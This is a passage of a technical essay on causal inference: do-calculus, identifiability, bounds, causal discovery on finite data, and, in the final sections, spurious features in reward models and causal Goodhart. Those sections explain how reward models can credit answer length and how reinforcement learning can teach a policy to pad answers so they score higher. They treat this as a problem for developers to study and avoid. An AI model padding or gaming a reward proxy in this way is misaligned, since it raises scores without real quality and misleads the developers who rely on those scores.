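**Rule 2: replacing an intervention with an observation.** Setting $Z$ and observing it lead to the same prediction if only the effects of $Z$ connect it to $Y$. Removing the arrows out of $Z$ leaves the back-door paths, and the rule requires that they are all blocked:

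$$P(y \mid do(x), do(z), w) = P(y \mid do(x), z, w) \quad \text{if } (Y \perp Z \mid X, W) \text{ in } G_{\overline{X}\,\underline{Z}}.$$

**Rule 3: dropping an intervention.** Setting $Z$ changes nothing if it has no effect on $Y$ in the circumstances:

$$P(y \mid do(x), do(z), w) = P(y \mid do(x), w) \quad \text{if } (Y \perp Z \mid X, W) \text{ in } G_{\overline{X}\,\overline{Z(W)}}.$$

Here $Z(W)$ contains the variables in $Z$ that do not affect any variable in $W$ after the arrows into $X$ are removed. The other variables in $Z$ keep their incoming arrows, because conditioning on an effect of such a variable can connect it to $Y$ through its causes.

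Bareinboim and colleagues derive the front-door formula in this way. Ordinary probability gives the first line, rule 2 the second and rule 3 the third:

$$\begin{aligned} P(y \mid do(x)) &= \sum_m P(y \mid do(x), m)\,P(m \mid do(x)) \\ &= \sum_m P(y \mid do(x), do(m))\,P(m \mid do(x)) \\ &= \sum_m P(y \mid do(m))\,P(m \mid do(x)). \end{aligned}$$

The third rule applies in the last line because length no longer affects the mark once somebody has decided whether the answer goes behind the button. The back-door formula then gives both factors.

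The rules can also yield formulas that are hard to guess. One example is the effect of $X$ on $Y$ in the chain $W \to Z \to X \to Y$, where one hidden variable causes both $W$ and $X$ and another causes both $W$ and $Y$. No set of recorded variables satisfies the back-door criterion. Conditioning on $W$ opens the path through the two hidden causes. Without $W$, the path through $Z$ stays open unless the analyst conditions on $Z$, which also opens the path through the hidden causes because $Z$ is a descendant of $W$.

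 Conditioning on $Z$ alone blocks that path, but $Z$ is an effect of the collider $W$, so it too opens the path through the hidden causes. The front-door formula fails as well, because $X$ affects $Y$ directly. But once somebody sets $Z$, the only open connection between $X$ and $Y$ is the effect of $X$. Bareinboim and colleagues use this to derive

$$P(y \mid do(x)) = \frac{\sum_w P(x, y \mid z, w)\,P(w)}{\sum_w P(x \mid z, w)\,P(w)},$$

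in which $z$ can be any value of $Z$.

*Pearl's Calculus of Intervention Is Complete* (Huang and Valtorta, 2012) proves that the three rules are enough to derive a formula for any identifiable effect. *Complete Identification Methods for the Causal Hierarchy* (Shpitser and Pearl, 2008) gives an algorithm that computes every identifiable effect and a description of the graphs in which an effect is not identifiable. If the algorithm finds no formula, none exists, so neither a cleverer derivation nor more data of the same kind would help.

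This completeness depends on what the analyst assumes and records. In the word-limit example, the instrumental ratio requires linearity as well as the graph. The rules use only the graph, so they find no formula for the effect of length. *On the Incompleteness of do-calculus for Universal Identifiability* (2026) also defines completeness for a specific identifiability problem, so a proof for one kind of problem may not apply to another.

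### A graph with no formula

The simplest graph with no formula for the effect of $X$ on $Y$ has an arrow from $X$ to $Y$ and a hidden common cause of both. To prove that no formula exists, it is enough to find two models with this graph that generate the same data but imply different effects.

Bareinboim and colleagues give such a pair. In both models, a hidden fair coin determines $X$. In the data, $Y$ is 1 in a quarter of cases with $X = 1$ and four fifths of cases with $X = 0$. The models differ only in what happens when somebody sets $X$ against the coin, which never occurs in the data. If $X$ is set to 1 although the coin would have made it 0, $Y$ is always 1 in the first model, but only a quarter of the time in the second. Setting $X$ to 1 for everyone therefore gives

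$$\tfrac{1}{2} \times \tfrac{1}{4} + \tfrac{1}{2} \times 1 = \tfrac{5}{8} \quad \text{in the first model,} \qquad \tfrac{1}{2} \times \tfrac{1}{4} + \tfrac{1}{2} \times \tfrac{1}{4} = \tfrac{1}{4} \quad \text{in the second.}$$

### Bounds

When no formula gives the effect, an analyst can still work out the range of effects that fit the data. Suppose nobody had recorded the difficulty of the questions in the first example. Half of all answers are long and 78% of those win approval, so long answers that win approval make up 39% of the total. If every answer were long, these would still win approval, and the lengthened short answers could add between 0 and 50 points. Approval would therefore be between 39% and 89%. By the same reasoning, it would be between 21% and 71% if every answer were short. The effect of length is therefore between −32 and +68 points.

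For a yes-or-no cause and outcome, this range is always 100 percentage points wide and always includes zero, so without further assumptions, even the sign of the effect cannot be determined from the data.

An instrument can narrow the range even if we don't assume linearity. Pearl describes the calculation for a clinical trial in which some patients ignore the treatment assigned to them. If the variables are yes-or-no, a patient's treatment can depend on the assignment in four ways, and the outcome can depend on the treatment in four ways, so patients fall into 16 types. The bounds are the smallest and largest effects that any mixture of these types can produce while matching the data.

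Applied to the word-limit example, the calculation can be short. Suppose the results are as follows, with "long" meaning over 200 words:

| | Long, high mark | Long, low mark | Short, high mark | Short, low mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exempt writers | 60% | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| Other writers | 0% | 0% | 40% | 60% |

The writers without an exemption are a random sample and all wrote short answers, so 40% of answers would get high marks if every answer were short. If every answer were long, the 80% of writers who use the exemption would still contribute 60 percentage points. The other 20% could add between 0 and 20 points, since the data contain no long answers by such writers. The total would therefore be between 60% and 80%, which puts the effect of length between +20 and +40 points.

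The instrumental ratio would give a single figure, (70 − 40) / 0.8 = 37.5 points. This is the average effect for writers who use the exemption, and it applies to everyone only if the others would respond the same way. More data would make the percentages more precise but not narrow the bounds.

### The causal hierarchy theorem

All these methods assume something about the graph or the instrument, and Bareinboim and colleagues prove that some such assumptions are unavoidable. They distinguish three layers of information about a system: the observed distribution, the distributions under every possible intervention, and counterfactuals, or what would have happened to the same cases under other conditions. For a given system, a higher layer collapses to a lower one if every model that matches the system on the lower layer also matches it on the higher one.

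The causal hierarchy theorem states that the structural causal models in which any layer collapses into the one below form a set of measure zero, so a model drawn at random from any smooth distribution has zero probability of collapse. Observational data are therefore almost never enough to answer all interventional questions without added assumptions, and experimental data are almost never enough to answer all counterfactual ones.

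Bareinboim and colleagues show that every model has a rival with the same observed distribution but different effects of intervention. In one of their examples, one fair coin decides whether a patient gets a treatment and a second decides whether the patient recovers, so the treatment has no effect. In the rival model, a patient gets the treatment when the two coins match, and recovers if the first coin shows heads. The treatment would also cure patients whose first coin shows tails and second shows heads, but they never get it because their coins differ. Both models produce the same records, in which treatment and recovery are independent. Treating everyone would leave the recovery rate at 50% in the first model and raise it to 75% in the rival.

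In *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference*, Ibeling and Icard (2021) prove a version of the theorem that does not depend on measuring the size of a set. They show that substantive causal inference without assumptions is possible only in a set of models that is "meager", meaning small in a topological sense.

Data can be informative even without assumptions. For example, the range of 39% to 89% for approval holds whatever the graph. But the theorem implies that data alone cannot reduce every such range to a single number.

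### Why causal discovery is still possible

Pearl and Verma inferred from observational data that sneezing makes people wipe their noses. This does not contradict the theorem, because they also assumed that simpler structures are preferable, and that assumption did not come from the data. It allowed them to exclude a single hidden cause of all four variables.

Pearl therefore classes faithfulness as a causal assumption, though one that analysts can make in the same form for every problem. Bareinboim and colleagues state that their theorem is not a general impossibility result, and they give the example that assuming faithfulness makes it possible to discover parts of a graph. Methods based on non-Gaussian noise are also consistent with the theorem, because they assume a particular form for the equations.

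Both sides appeal to sets of measure zero, but their claims are compatible. Defenders of faithfulness argue that models with accidental independences are vanishingly rare, while the theorem implies that practically every model has a rival, which may itself be one of those rare models. In the coin example, the rival fits the records only because the treatment misses exactly the patients it would cure. This model is possible under the theorem but violates faithfulness.

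Faithfulness does not help when a rival needs no such coincidence, as when every pair of recorded variables is dependent in every context.

When discovery yields an equivalence class instead of one graph, the analyst can compute the effect in each graph in the class and check whether the answers agree, as they do for some effects in the sprinkler graph. Bareinboim and colleagues cite algorithms that compute effects from a class of graphs, which is considerably harder than computing them from one.

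## How reliable causal discovery is on finite and real data

The results so far assume unlimited data. With limited data, an analyst has to judge whether a correlation is zero or only small, and an algorithm that relies on faithfulness draws opposite conclusions in the two cases. If it mistakes a small correlation for zero, it can miss a strong cause.

### Pointwise and uniform consistency

Suppose a test has to decide whether $X$ affects $Y$ and may also answer "no conclusion". Let $e_n(P)$ be the probability that it gives a wrong answer from $n$ records when the true distribution is $P$. Robins, Scheines and colleagues (2003), in *Uniform consistency in causal inference*, distinguish two properties:

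$$\text{pointwise consistency: } \lim_{n\to\infty} e_n(P) = 0 \text{ for every } P, \qquad \text{uniform consistency: } \lim_{n\to\infty} \sup_P e_n(P) = 0.$$

The supremum covers every allowed distribution $P$ in which the effect is either zero or at least some chosen size. With a uniformly consistent test, some number of records keeps the error rate below, say, 5% for all of these distributions. If the test is only pointwise consistent, the number required depends on $P$, which the analyst doesn't know.

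Robins and colleagues illustrate the problem with smoking. Let $X$ be the number of cigarettes a person smokes, $Y$ a later measure of disease, and $Z$ a hidden common cause, all with variance one:

$$X = aZ + \varepsilon_X, \qquad Y = bX + cZ + \varepsilon_Y.$$

The correlation between smoking and disease is $b + ac$. With $a = 0.9$, $c = -0.8$ and $b = 0.72$, it is exactly zero even though smoking has a large effect. Faithfulness excludes this case, but it allows $b = 0.70$, which gives a correlation of −0.02. An analyst with 1,000 records who tests at the usual 5% level would miss this correlation about 90% of the time, and would then conclude that smoking is harmless. An 80% chance of detecting the correlation would require about 20,000 records, or about two million if $b = 0.718$.

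However many records there are, the test will give the wrong answer for some value of $b$ close to 0.72. Robins and colleagues prove that no uniformly consistent test for an effect exists when there may be a hidden common cause. There are also no valid confidence intervals that eventually exclude the wrong values. Pearl and Verma's test for a genuine cause has the same weakness, and recording more variables does not remove it in linear systems with normal noise.

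The problem can arise even when no causes are hidden. In the sneezing example, colds and hay fever cause sneezing, which makes people wipe their noses. Consider a rival graph in which colds and hay fever cause wiping directly, and colds, hay fever and wiping all cause sneezing. In the rival, sneezing has no effect on wiping, yet the rival can come as close as we like to generating the same data without violating faithfulness. So if the time order is unknown, no estimate of sneezing's effect on wiping is uniformly consistent.

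Uniformly consistent tests exist if the analyst knows the time order and has recorded every common cause, and if the common causes take a limited number of values. They also exist for randomised experiments, because randomisation removes the arrow from $Z$ to $X$.

These are worst-case results, and a Bayesian analysis gives less pessimistic ones. Suppose an analyst gives each graph a fixed prior probability and puts a smooth prior distribution on the strengths of its arrows. As the sample grows, only closer and closer cancellations can mislead the test, and these become less and less probable. If smoking and disease remain uncorrelated, the analyst will eventually be confident that smoking has no effect on disease. But if the analyst's prior probability that the two have no common cause is very low relative to the sample size, the data can never establish whether there is an effect.

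### How common near-cancellations are

Zhang and Spirtes (2012), in *Strong Faithfulness and Uniform Consistency in Causal Inference*, restore uniform consistency with a stronger assumption, $\lambda$-strong-faithfulness. For linear systems with normal noise, it requires every partial correlation (the correlation between two variables when others are held fixed) to exceed $\lambda$ in absolute value unless the graph forces it to be zero. If this holds for some fixed $\lambda$ and no variables are hidden, algorithms such as PC are uniformly consistent.

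Unlike exact failures of faithfulness, failures of this stronger assumption have positive measure. Uhler, Raskutti and colleagues (2012), in *Geometry of the faithfulness assumption in causal inference*, estimated how often it fails by generating 10,000 random graphs for each setting, with edge strengths drawn uniformly between −1 and 1. For graphs with ten variables and an average of two neighbours each, the assumption failed nearly always for $\lambda = 0.1$, about 90% of the time for $\lambda = 0.01$, and about 70% of the time for $\lambda = 0.001$. Detecting a correlation of 0.01 with 80% probability takes about 80,000 records, and detecting one of 0.001 takes about eight million.

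A graph fails if even one partial correlation is small, and ten variables have up to 11,520 partial correlations, so these figures do not mean that most arrows would be wrong. PC also doesn't need all the partial correlations to be large. Uhler and colleagues prove that, for the ones it essentially does need, the share of failures is at least $1 - (1-\lambda)^m$, where $m$ depends on the graph. With ten variables, their formulas give the following minimum shares.

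| Graph with ten variables | $m$ | $\lambda = 0.1$ | $\lambda = 0.01$ | $\lambda = 0.001$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree, with one route between any two variables | 9 | 61% | 9% | 1% |
| Single ring, ignoring the direction of the arrows | 28 | 95% | 25% | 3% |
| One variable affecting another by eight separate routes | 1,032 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 64% |

In a tree, effects cannot cancel, so failures come from weak arrows. When Uhler and colleagues excluded arrow strengths close to zero, failures became much rarer in trees but remained almost as common in graphs with many routes between variables, where strong effects can still cancel. The conservative version of PC needs fewer conditions, but those conditions failed only slightly less often in the simulations.

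The figures depend on how the strengths are distributed. Uhler and colleagues note that they would be higher if more of the strengths were near zero, and lower if more were near −1 and 1. Real strengths may well not be spread evenly, as they are here. But the usual defence of faithfulness assumes that strengths come from a smooth distribution, and an even spread is smooth.

Much of the difficulty comes from not knowing the causal order. If the order is known and there are no hidden variables, the analyst only has to test whether each direct effect is zero, and it no longer matters if effects along different causal paths cancel out.

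### Settling for approximately correct effects

Strong faithfulness assumes there are no weak arrows, which is implausible in most fields. *A Uniformly Consistent Estimator of Causal Effects Under The k-Triangle-Faithfulness Assumption* (Spirtes and Zhang, 2014) allows weak arrows. Under its revised goal, the method may omit an arrow with a small effect, but it must accurately estimate the effects it reports.

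Their assumption applies to triangles, meaning three variables that are all adjacent to one another. If $e$ is the direct effect between two of them, then their partial correlation $\rho$ must satisfy

$$|\rho| \ge k\,|e|$$

whenever the variables held fixed leave the path through the third variable open. A small correlation then implies a small effect. If the common cause in the smoking example were recorded, the three variables would form a triangle with $e = 0.70$ and $|\rho| = 0.02$, a ratio of about 0.03. Setting $k = 0.05$ would exclude this case, but would still allow an effect of 0.01 with a correlation of 0.001. Zhang and Spirtes suggest that social scientists already make a similar assumption when they interpret regression coefficients causally and drop the insignificant ones.

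The method answers "unknown" in some cases. It needs more computation than PC and holds more variables fixed when testing partial correlations, which makes real dependence harder to detect. The proof covers linear systems with normal noise, a fixed number of variables and no hidden common causes. Spirtes and Zhang say it is unclear whether their assumption is substantially more likely to hold than strong faithfulness, or whether all their changes make the estimates substantially more accurate in practice.

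Methods that don't assume faithfulness also have trouble with limited data. Ni points out that LiNGAM, which uses non-Gaussian noise to find the causal direction, gets little information from a finite sample if the noise is close to Gaussian.

### Why conditional independence is hard to test

The calculations above used linear systems with normal noise, where an analyst can test for conditional independence by checking whether a partial correlation is zero. Without such restrictions, testing for conditional independence is itself difficult. Shah and Peters (2018), in *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure*, consider tests of whether $X$ and $Y$ are independent given a continuous variable $Z$, such as whether an answer's length and rating are independent given a continuous measure of its quality.

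Shah and Peters prove that if a conditional independence test falsely reports dependence less than 5% of the time for every conditionally independent distribution with a density, it also has at most a 5% chance of detecting any real dependence. Such a test is no better than ignoring the data and reporting dependence at random 5% of the time.

The reason is that $X$ and $Y$ could change arbitrarily sharply with $Z$. Suppose $Z$ is a temperature, and $X$ and $Y$ are both 1 when its tenth decimal digit is odd and 0 when it is even. Given the exact temperature, both are fixed and therefore independent. But among records with nearly the same temperature, $X$ and $Y$ still vary and always agree, which looks like perfect dependence. If a test has to allow for every such case, no amount of agreement can count as evidence that $X$ and $Y$ are dependent given $Z$.

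If $Z$ takes only two values, this difficulty disappears, because the analyst can test for independence separately at each value. Testing without conditioning is also easier, because the analyst can shuffle the values of $Y$ among the records many times and check whether dependence is stronger in the original data than in the shuffled versions.

With a continuous $Z$, the analyst has to assume something about how $X$ and $Y$ depend on it. A natural approach is to predict both variables from $Z$ and test whether the residuals are independent. Shah and Peters show how this can fail. Let

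$$X = Z N_X, \qquad Y = Z N_Y,$$

where $Z$, $N_X$ and $N_Y$ are independent and normally distributed with mean zero. $X$ and $Y$ are independent given $Z$, but both residuals tend to be large when $Z$ is far from zero, so they are dependent and the test can wrongly reject conditional independence.

Shah and Peters therefore test only whether the residuals are correlated, and in this example they are not. Their test is reliable if the regressions predict $X$ and $Y$ well enough that the product of their mean squared errors shrinks faster than $1/n$. This requirement is fairly mild, and analysts have more experience choosing regression methods than conditional independence tests. But the test misses any dependence that leaves the residuals uncorrelated.

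Robins and colleagues also conclude that measuring and adjusting for everything that precedes $X$ and $Y$ does not guarantee a uniformly consistent test for an effect of $X$ on $Y$. No such test exists if the common causes are continuous and nothing is assumed about how smoothly the other variables depend on them.

### How early errors spread

PC uses the result of each test to decide which tests to run next, so one error can cause others. When it tests a pair of variables, it conditions only on variables that are still adjacent to one of them. If it wrongly deletes a line, it may never try the set that would have separated another pair, and may then keep a line it should have deleted.

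Colombo and Maathuis (2014), in *Order-Independent Constraint-Based Causal Structure Learning*, show that PC's output can also depend on the order in which the analyst lists the variables. The order makes no difference when the tests are perfect, but with real data it can affect which lines PC keeps, which separating sets it records and how it directs the arrows.

The sprinkler graph shows how this can happen. Rain and sprinkler use are independent given the season. Suppose that in a small sample they also appear independent given whether the pavement is wet. PC records whichever of these it tries first as the separating set. If the season comes first in the list, PC correctly makes wetness a collider. If wetness comes first, the season is missing from the separating set, so PC makes the season the collider, with arrows into it from rain and sprinkler use. PC also leaves the line between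 wetness and slipperiness undirected, because no arrow points into wetness.

### Simulated data can give the order away

Researchers often evaluate discovery algorithms on simulated data because they know the graph that generated it. A good score may not carry over to real data, because variances in simulated data tend to grow along the causal order. An algorithm can exploit this by sorting the variables by variance, and then it only has to find which earlier variables affect each later one.

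Reisach and colleagues introduced varsortability to measure this pattern. It is the degree to which the order of increasing variance agrees with the causal order. They found that high varsortability could explain why some algorithms perform so well on commonly simulated data, and that a simple baseline method could match them. On standardised data, the same algorithms could not find even the equivalence class of the true graph. Varsortability may be only moderate in real data.

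Standardising the variables does not fully fix the benchmark, because a pattern remains in the covariances. In the chain $X \to Y \to W$, with every effect and every noise variance equal to one, the correlation is 0.71 between $X$ and $Y$ and 0.82 between $Y$ and $W$. An algorithm could exploit this increase along the chain even after standardisation.

### A test against gene knockouts

A stricter evaluation compares an algorithm's conclusions with the results of real interventions. Colombo and Maathuis used a yeast dataset that records the activity of 5,361 genes. It contains observational data from 63 ordinary yeast organisms and experimental data from 234 strains, each with a single gene disabled.

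Colombo and Maathuis first ran PC on the observational part with the genes in 25 random orders. Each run produced about 5,000 lines. About 1,500 of them appeared in every run, another 1,500 in at least half, and the remaining 2,000 or so in at most half. Such instability is unsurprising with only 63 records. At the 1% significance level they used, a correlation between two genes has to exceed about 0.32 in a sample of that size to count as evidence of dependence.

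They then estimated how strongly the genes affect one another. For each order, they computed the effects in the graphs of the equivalence class that PC found, and ranked the pairs of genes by the smallest size each effect took across those graphs. They compared these rankings with the largest effects in the knockout experiments. An earlier published ranking, based on the original order of the genes, had done significantly better than random guessing. Some of the 25 new rankings did much better than the published one, while others were indistinguishable from guessing.

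The published ranking therefore succeeded partly by luck, because the order in which a dataset lists its genes has no causal meaning. Colombo and Maathuis also developed versions of PC that remove some or all of this dependence on order. These versions performed about as well as the original with few variables and better with many.

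## What makes a reward feature spurious

The developer of a reward model needs to know which features of an answer, such as its accuracy, tone or length, would change the reward if somebody changed them. This doesn't require the whole causal graph behind people's ratings, and it is a narrower problem than recovering a network of thousands of genes. But it is often unclear what it means to change one feature of a text and leave the rest alone.

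### Changing one feature at a time

Fix a prompt, let $F_1, \dots, F_k$ be the features of an answer to it, and write $F_{-j}$ for all of them except $F_j$. Feature $F_j$ is a cause of the reward $R$ if there are two values $a$ and $b$, and some setting $f$ of the other features, such that

$$E[R \mid do(F_j = a,\; F_{-j} = f)] \neq E[R \mid do(F_j = b,\; F_{-j} = f)].$$

A feature is spurious if it predicts reward in the training data but the two sides are equal for every choice of $a$, $b$ and $f$.

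The true reward $R$ is how good the raters whose judgement counts would find the answer. If those raters like padding, length is a cause of reward, and a model is correct to give credit for it. A developer who considers this preference a bias disagrees with the raters, but the model has still learned from them correctly.

The definition compares answers to the same prompt because preference data contain only such comparisons. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, point out that adding to the reward any amount that depends only on the prompt leaves every preference between two answers unchanged, so the data can determine only differences in reward. Whether and how a feature matters can also depend on the prompt. In one of their examples, conciseness improves an answer up to some best level, which is higher for a summary than for creative writing.

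*Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues, 2021) studies tests in which someone edits one aspect of a text and checks whether a model's prediction changes. For example, changing "Great shoes!" to "Bad shoes!" in a product review should perhaps not change how helpful a model expects readers to find the review. The paper defines the edited text as the one we would have seen if that aspect had been different, "leaving all else fixed".

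That phrase can mean two things. An enthusiastic reviewer may write a longer and more detailed review, which helps readers. Making the reviewer less enthusiastic before they wrote would also reduce the detail and make the review less helpful, whereas editing the enthusiasm out of the finished text would leave the detail in place. Veitch and colleagues use the first meaning, so a model whose predictions never respond to enthusiasm must also ignore any detail the enthusiasm produced. The definition above uses the second, so enthusiasm is spurious if readers care only about the detail.

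Some features cannot change alone. For example, adding a worked example makes a text longer unless the writer cuts something else. To change length alone, a writer has to add words that alter no other feature on the list, and whether such words exist depends on the list. Whether length counts as spurious therefore always depends on which other features are listed.

### An example with exact weights

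Let $U$ be the care a writer takes, $C$ the quality of the answer (in earlier sections $C$ stood for care) and $L$ its length, all measured from their averages. Suppose that

$$C = U + N_C, \qquad L = U + N_L, \qquad R = 2C,$$

where $U$, $N_C$ and $N_L$ are independent standard normal variables. Quality and length each have variance 2, and their covariance is 1. Length has a correlation of 0.5 with reward and no effect on it.

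A linear reward model predicts $R$ as $aC + bL$. The weights with the smallest average squared error satisfy

$$a\,\mathrm{Var}(C) + b\,\mathrm{Cov}(C,L) = \mathrm{Cov}(C,R), \qquad a\,\mathrm{Cov}(C,L) + b\,\mathrm{Var}(L) = \mathrm{Cov}(L,R),$$

which here means $2a + b = 4$ and $a + 2b = 2$. The solution is $a = 2$ and $b = 0$. Ordinary training finds the true reward function, even though care affects both features and nobody recorded it. A correlation between a feature and the reward is thus not enough to give the feature spurious weight. Something else has to go wrong.

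### Four ways to get the weights wrong

**A shared cause, with the true cause missing.** If the model has no access to quality, it predicts reward from length alone, and the best weight on length is $\mathrm{Cov}(L,R)/\mathrm{Var}(L) = 1$. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* describes this case with informativeness as the common cause of length and quality. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) also attributes the correlation between irrelevant and relevant features to a common cause or to biases in how developers collect data.

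**Selection.** A feature can become spurious when the rating affects which answers are kept as data. Suppose quality and length are unrelated. A good answer gets a high mark half of the time, depending on the rater's mood, and a bad one never does. An archive keeps an answer only if it is long or got a high mark. Among the good answers in the archive, every short one has a high mark, but only half of the long ones do. A model trained on the archive will therefore penalise length, even if it measures quality perfectly. If the archive had selected answers by quality and length alone, the two features would have become correlated, but a model given both would still have put no weight on length.

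**Noisy measurement of the true cause.** Return to the linear example, and suppose the model sees quality only with an independent standard normal error, as $C^* = C + N$. The variance of this measurement is 3, so the equations become

$$3a + b = 4, \qquad a + 2b = 2,$$

and the weights are 1.2 on measured quality and 0.4 on length. Ten more units of length now raise the predicted reward by 4 and the true reward by nothing.

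This is the right answer to the question that training poses. Since $C^*$ is imperfect, length carries further information about the writer's care, and so about quality. Using it lowers the average squared error from 2.67 to 2.4. If the measurement error has variance $v$, the weight on length is

$$b = \frac{2v}{3 + 2v},$$

which rises from 0 towards 1 as the measurement gets worse. The number of records does not appear in the formula, so collecting more of them won't help. A reward model receives the full text, but it may judge accuracy poorly and can count words almost perfectly, and a feature that is easy to measure then takes over weight from one that is hard to measure.

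**Features that always vary together.** If quality $C$ and length $L$ are equal in every record, then $aC + bL = (a+b)C$, and any two weights that add up to 2 fit perfectly. Ten units of padding would add nothing to the predicted reward if the weights were 2 and 0, but would add 20 if they were 0 and 2. A training method that penalizes large weights would give 1 and 1, which is also wrong.

Features that nearly always go together cause a milder version of the problem. When the ratings are noisy, the number of records needed to estimate the weight on length to a given precision is proportional to $1/(1-\rho^2)$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between the features. A correlation of 0.9 multiplies the records needed by about 5, and a correlation of 0.99 by about 50. Consistent with this, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar found that the stronger a correlation was in a reward model's training data,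 the less accurate the model was on answers that broke it.

The remedy for a spurious association depends on its source. Veitch and colleagues prove that if an outcome and an irrelevant aspect of the text share a cause, a model that ignores the aspect must give scores that are statistically independent of it. If the two are instead associated because of how the examples were selected, and the association is purely spurious, the scores must be independent of the aspect among texts with the same outcome. (An association is purely spurious if, once we know the aspect and the part of the text it does not influence, the rest of the text does not help predict the outcome.) A developer can train a model to meet either condition, but the two are generally incompatible, so the developer has to know which applies.

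Veitch and colleagues acknowledge that even the condition for shared causes can mislead when an omitted variable affects both the aspect and the rest of the text. Care is such a variable in the linear example. The true reward function, $2C$, correlates with length, so it violates the condition. The best linear prediction that is independent of length is $2C - L$, and a model trained to make it would deduct ten points for ten units of harmless padding.

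### What a rater can see

When we compare text length with ratings, the writer's care is a hidden common cause of both. But if the rater sees only the text, care can affect the rating only through the text. Conditioning on the whole text therefore blocks the path care → text → rating, and no confounding remains.

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar make this precise by treating a prompt and two answers as a treatment that a rater receives, like a drug in a trial. The recorded choices then show what raters would choose for any such combination, under three assumptions:

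1. The recorded choice is the one the rater would make when given that combination.
2. No hidden variable affects both which combination a rater gets and which answer the rater prefers.
3. Every combination has some chance of occurring.

The second assumption concerns who rates the texts. It holds if software assigns prompts and answers to raters at random, but it can fail if raters write their own prompts, as chatbot users do. In Kobalczyk and van der Schaar's example, medical experts ask about niche topics, get answers full of jargon, and like them because of their profession. Other users ask different questions and might dislike the same answers. Expertise is then a confounder, and the developer has to estimate preferences separately for experts and others. Assigning prompts at random would remove the confounding, but the two groups would still want different things, and a model fitted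 to their average preferences might suit neither.

The third assumption cannot hold for the texts themselves, because there are too many of them. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar instead assume that some set of features captures everything about a text that affects its reward, and that every combination of those features can occur. Under these assumptions, a model can use rated texts to predict preferences about an unrated text with the same features.

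The requirement that ordinary preference data are most likely to violate is that every combination of features can appear. Complete answers are rarely succinct, and answers about professional topics are rarely informal. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar note that when one feature always accompanies another, nobody can separate their effects. When raters see only the text and do not choose it, the developer has little reason to worry about hidden causes of the rating. The more likely problems are that some combinations of features are missing from the data, or that the model extracts an important feature badly.

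### Causal Goodhart

As the first section showed, a spurious weight does harm once a policy acts on the predictions. Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target, covers this and several other failures. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) separates failures caused by selecting cases with a high score from those caused by intervening.

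If a score equals the goal plus noise, selecting the highest scores tends to select for a lot of noise (regressional Goodhart). Very high scores may also come from unusual cases in which the usual relation between score and goal no longer holds (extremal Goodhart). In causal Goodhart, an intervention breaks that relation. Manheim and Garrabrant describe three forms of causal Goodhart, which the example of care and length can illustrate.

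- **Metric manipulation.** Someone sets the metric directly. If the metric is length, padding does this. Their own example is a teacher who changes pupils' grades.
- **Intervention on an intermediary.** Someone changes a variable on the path from goal to metric. If good answers tend to cite sources, and a model scores answers by their citations, adding citations to a bad answer raises its score and leaves its quality as it was.
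- **Intervention on a shared cause.** If every writer takes the greatest possible care, both quality and length rise. But $U$ no longer varies, so length stops carrying any information about quality, and choosing longer answers from then on achieves nothing.

Manheim and Garrabrant stress that causal Goodhart can occur even when the person intervening understands the causal relations perfectly, as the last form shows.

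In the linear example, the predictions of the model with weights of 1.2 and 0.4 are the true conditional averages of the reward. If a developer selects unedited answers with a predicted reward of 4, their average true reward is therefore also 4. Length helps the prediction here because longer answers come from more careful writers. But if a writer intervenes by adding ten units of padding to an average answer, the prediction rises to 4 while the true reward stays at 0.

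Sources differ on what counts as causal Goodhart. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) applies the term when selecting answers by a length-based score yields longer answers of no higher quality, and says the result should look much like regressional Goodhart. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) also describes causal Goodhart broadly, as a non-causal relation between proxy and goal in which intervening on one may not affect the other. Manheim and Garrabrant would classify pure selection on an overlooked shared cause as regressional or extremal. Their narrower usage seems preferable, because selecting by length among answers that people wrote normally still favours careful writers. Reinforcement learning is more dangerous than choosing the best of several existing answers, because it changes how the policy writes and can teach it to pad.

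Over-optimising a measure can be useless or harmful. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, call these the weak and strong forms of Goodhart's law, and prove that which one occurs depends on how often the gap between measure and goal takes extreme values. Padding in the linear example is useless, but it would be harmful if readers minded it or if writing it took effort away from quality.

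### Testing length with a random style instruction

Pearl and Verma's time-ordered definitions of genuine cause and spurious association require an earlier variable that affects the suspected feature. Developers can supply one, for example by asking a random half of a website's writers to answer at length. The instruction $Z$ comes before the length $L$, which comes before the rating $R$.

As in the first section, half of the writers are careful. Without the instruction, 80% of careful writers and 20% of careless ones write long answers. Suppose the instruction raises these figures to 95% and 85% and has no other effect. Then 90% of the answers in the instructed group are long, compared with 50% in the other group. The table gives the share of high marks in three possible worlds. In the first two, raters behave as in the earlier example. In the third, careful writers get high marks for 90%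 of their long answers and 70% of their short ones, and careless writers for 50% and 30%.

| Raters respond to | All answers, with and without the instruction | Long answers only, with and without the instruction | Verdict on length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length only | 67% and 55% | 70% and 70% | Genuine cause |
| Care only | 55% and 55% | 56% and 70% | Spurious |
| Both | 68% and 60% | 71% and 82% | Undecided |

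In the length-only world, the instruction raises the marks, but it makes no difference among answers of the same length (short answers get 40% in both groups). This is the pattern when length is a genuine cause of the marks. In the care-only world, the instruction changes length but not the marks, although long answers still get better marks than short ones. Under the definition, that association between length and marks is spurious.

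In the third world, length affects the marks but fails the test for a genuine cause. Length is a collider between the instruction and care. Many people who write long answers when instructed to are careless and would otherwise have been brief, so their answers do worse than uninstructed answers of the same length. Length also fails the test for a spurious association, because the instruction raises the marks overall. *Pearls of Causality #9* at one point treats every potential cause that fails the genuine test as spurious, and this case is a counterexample.

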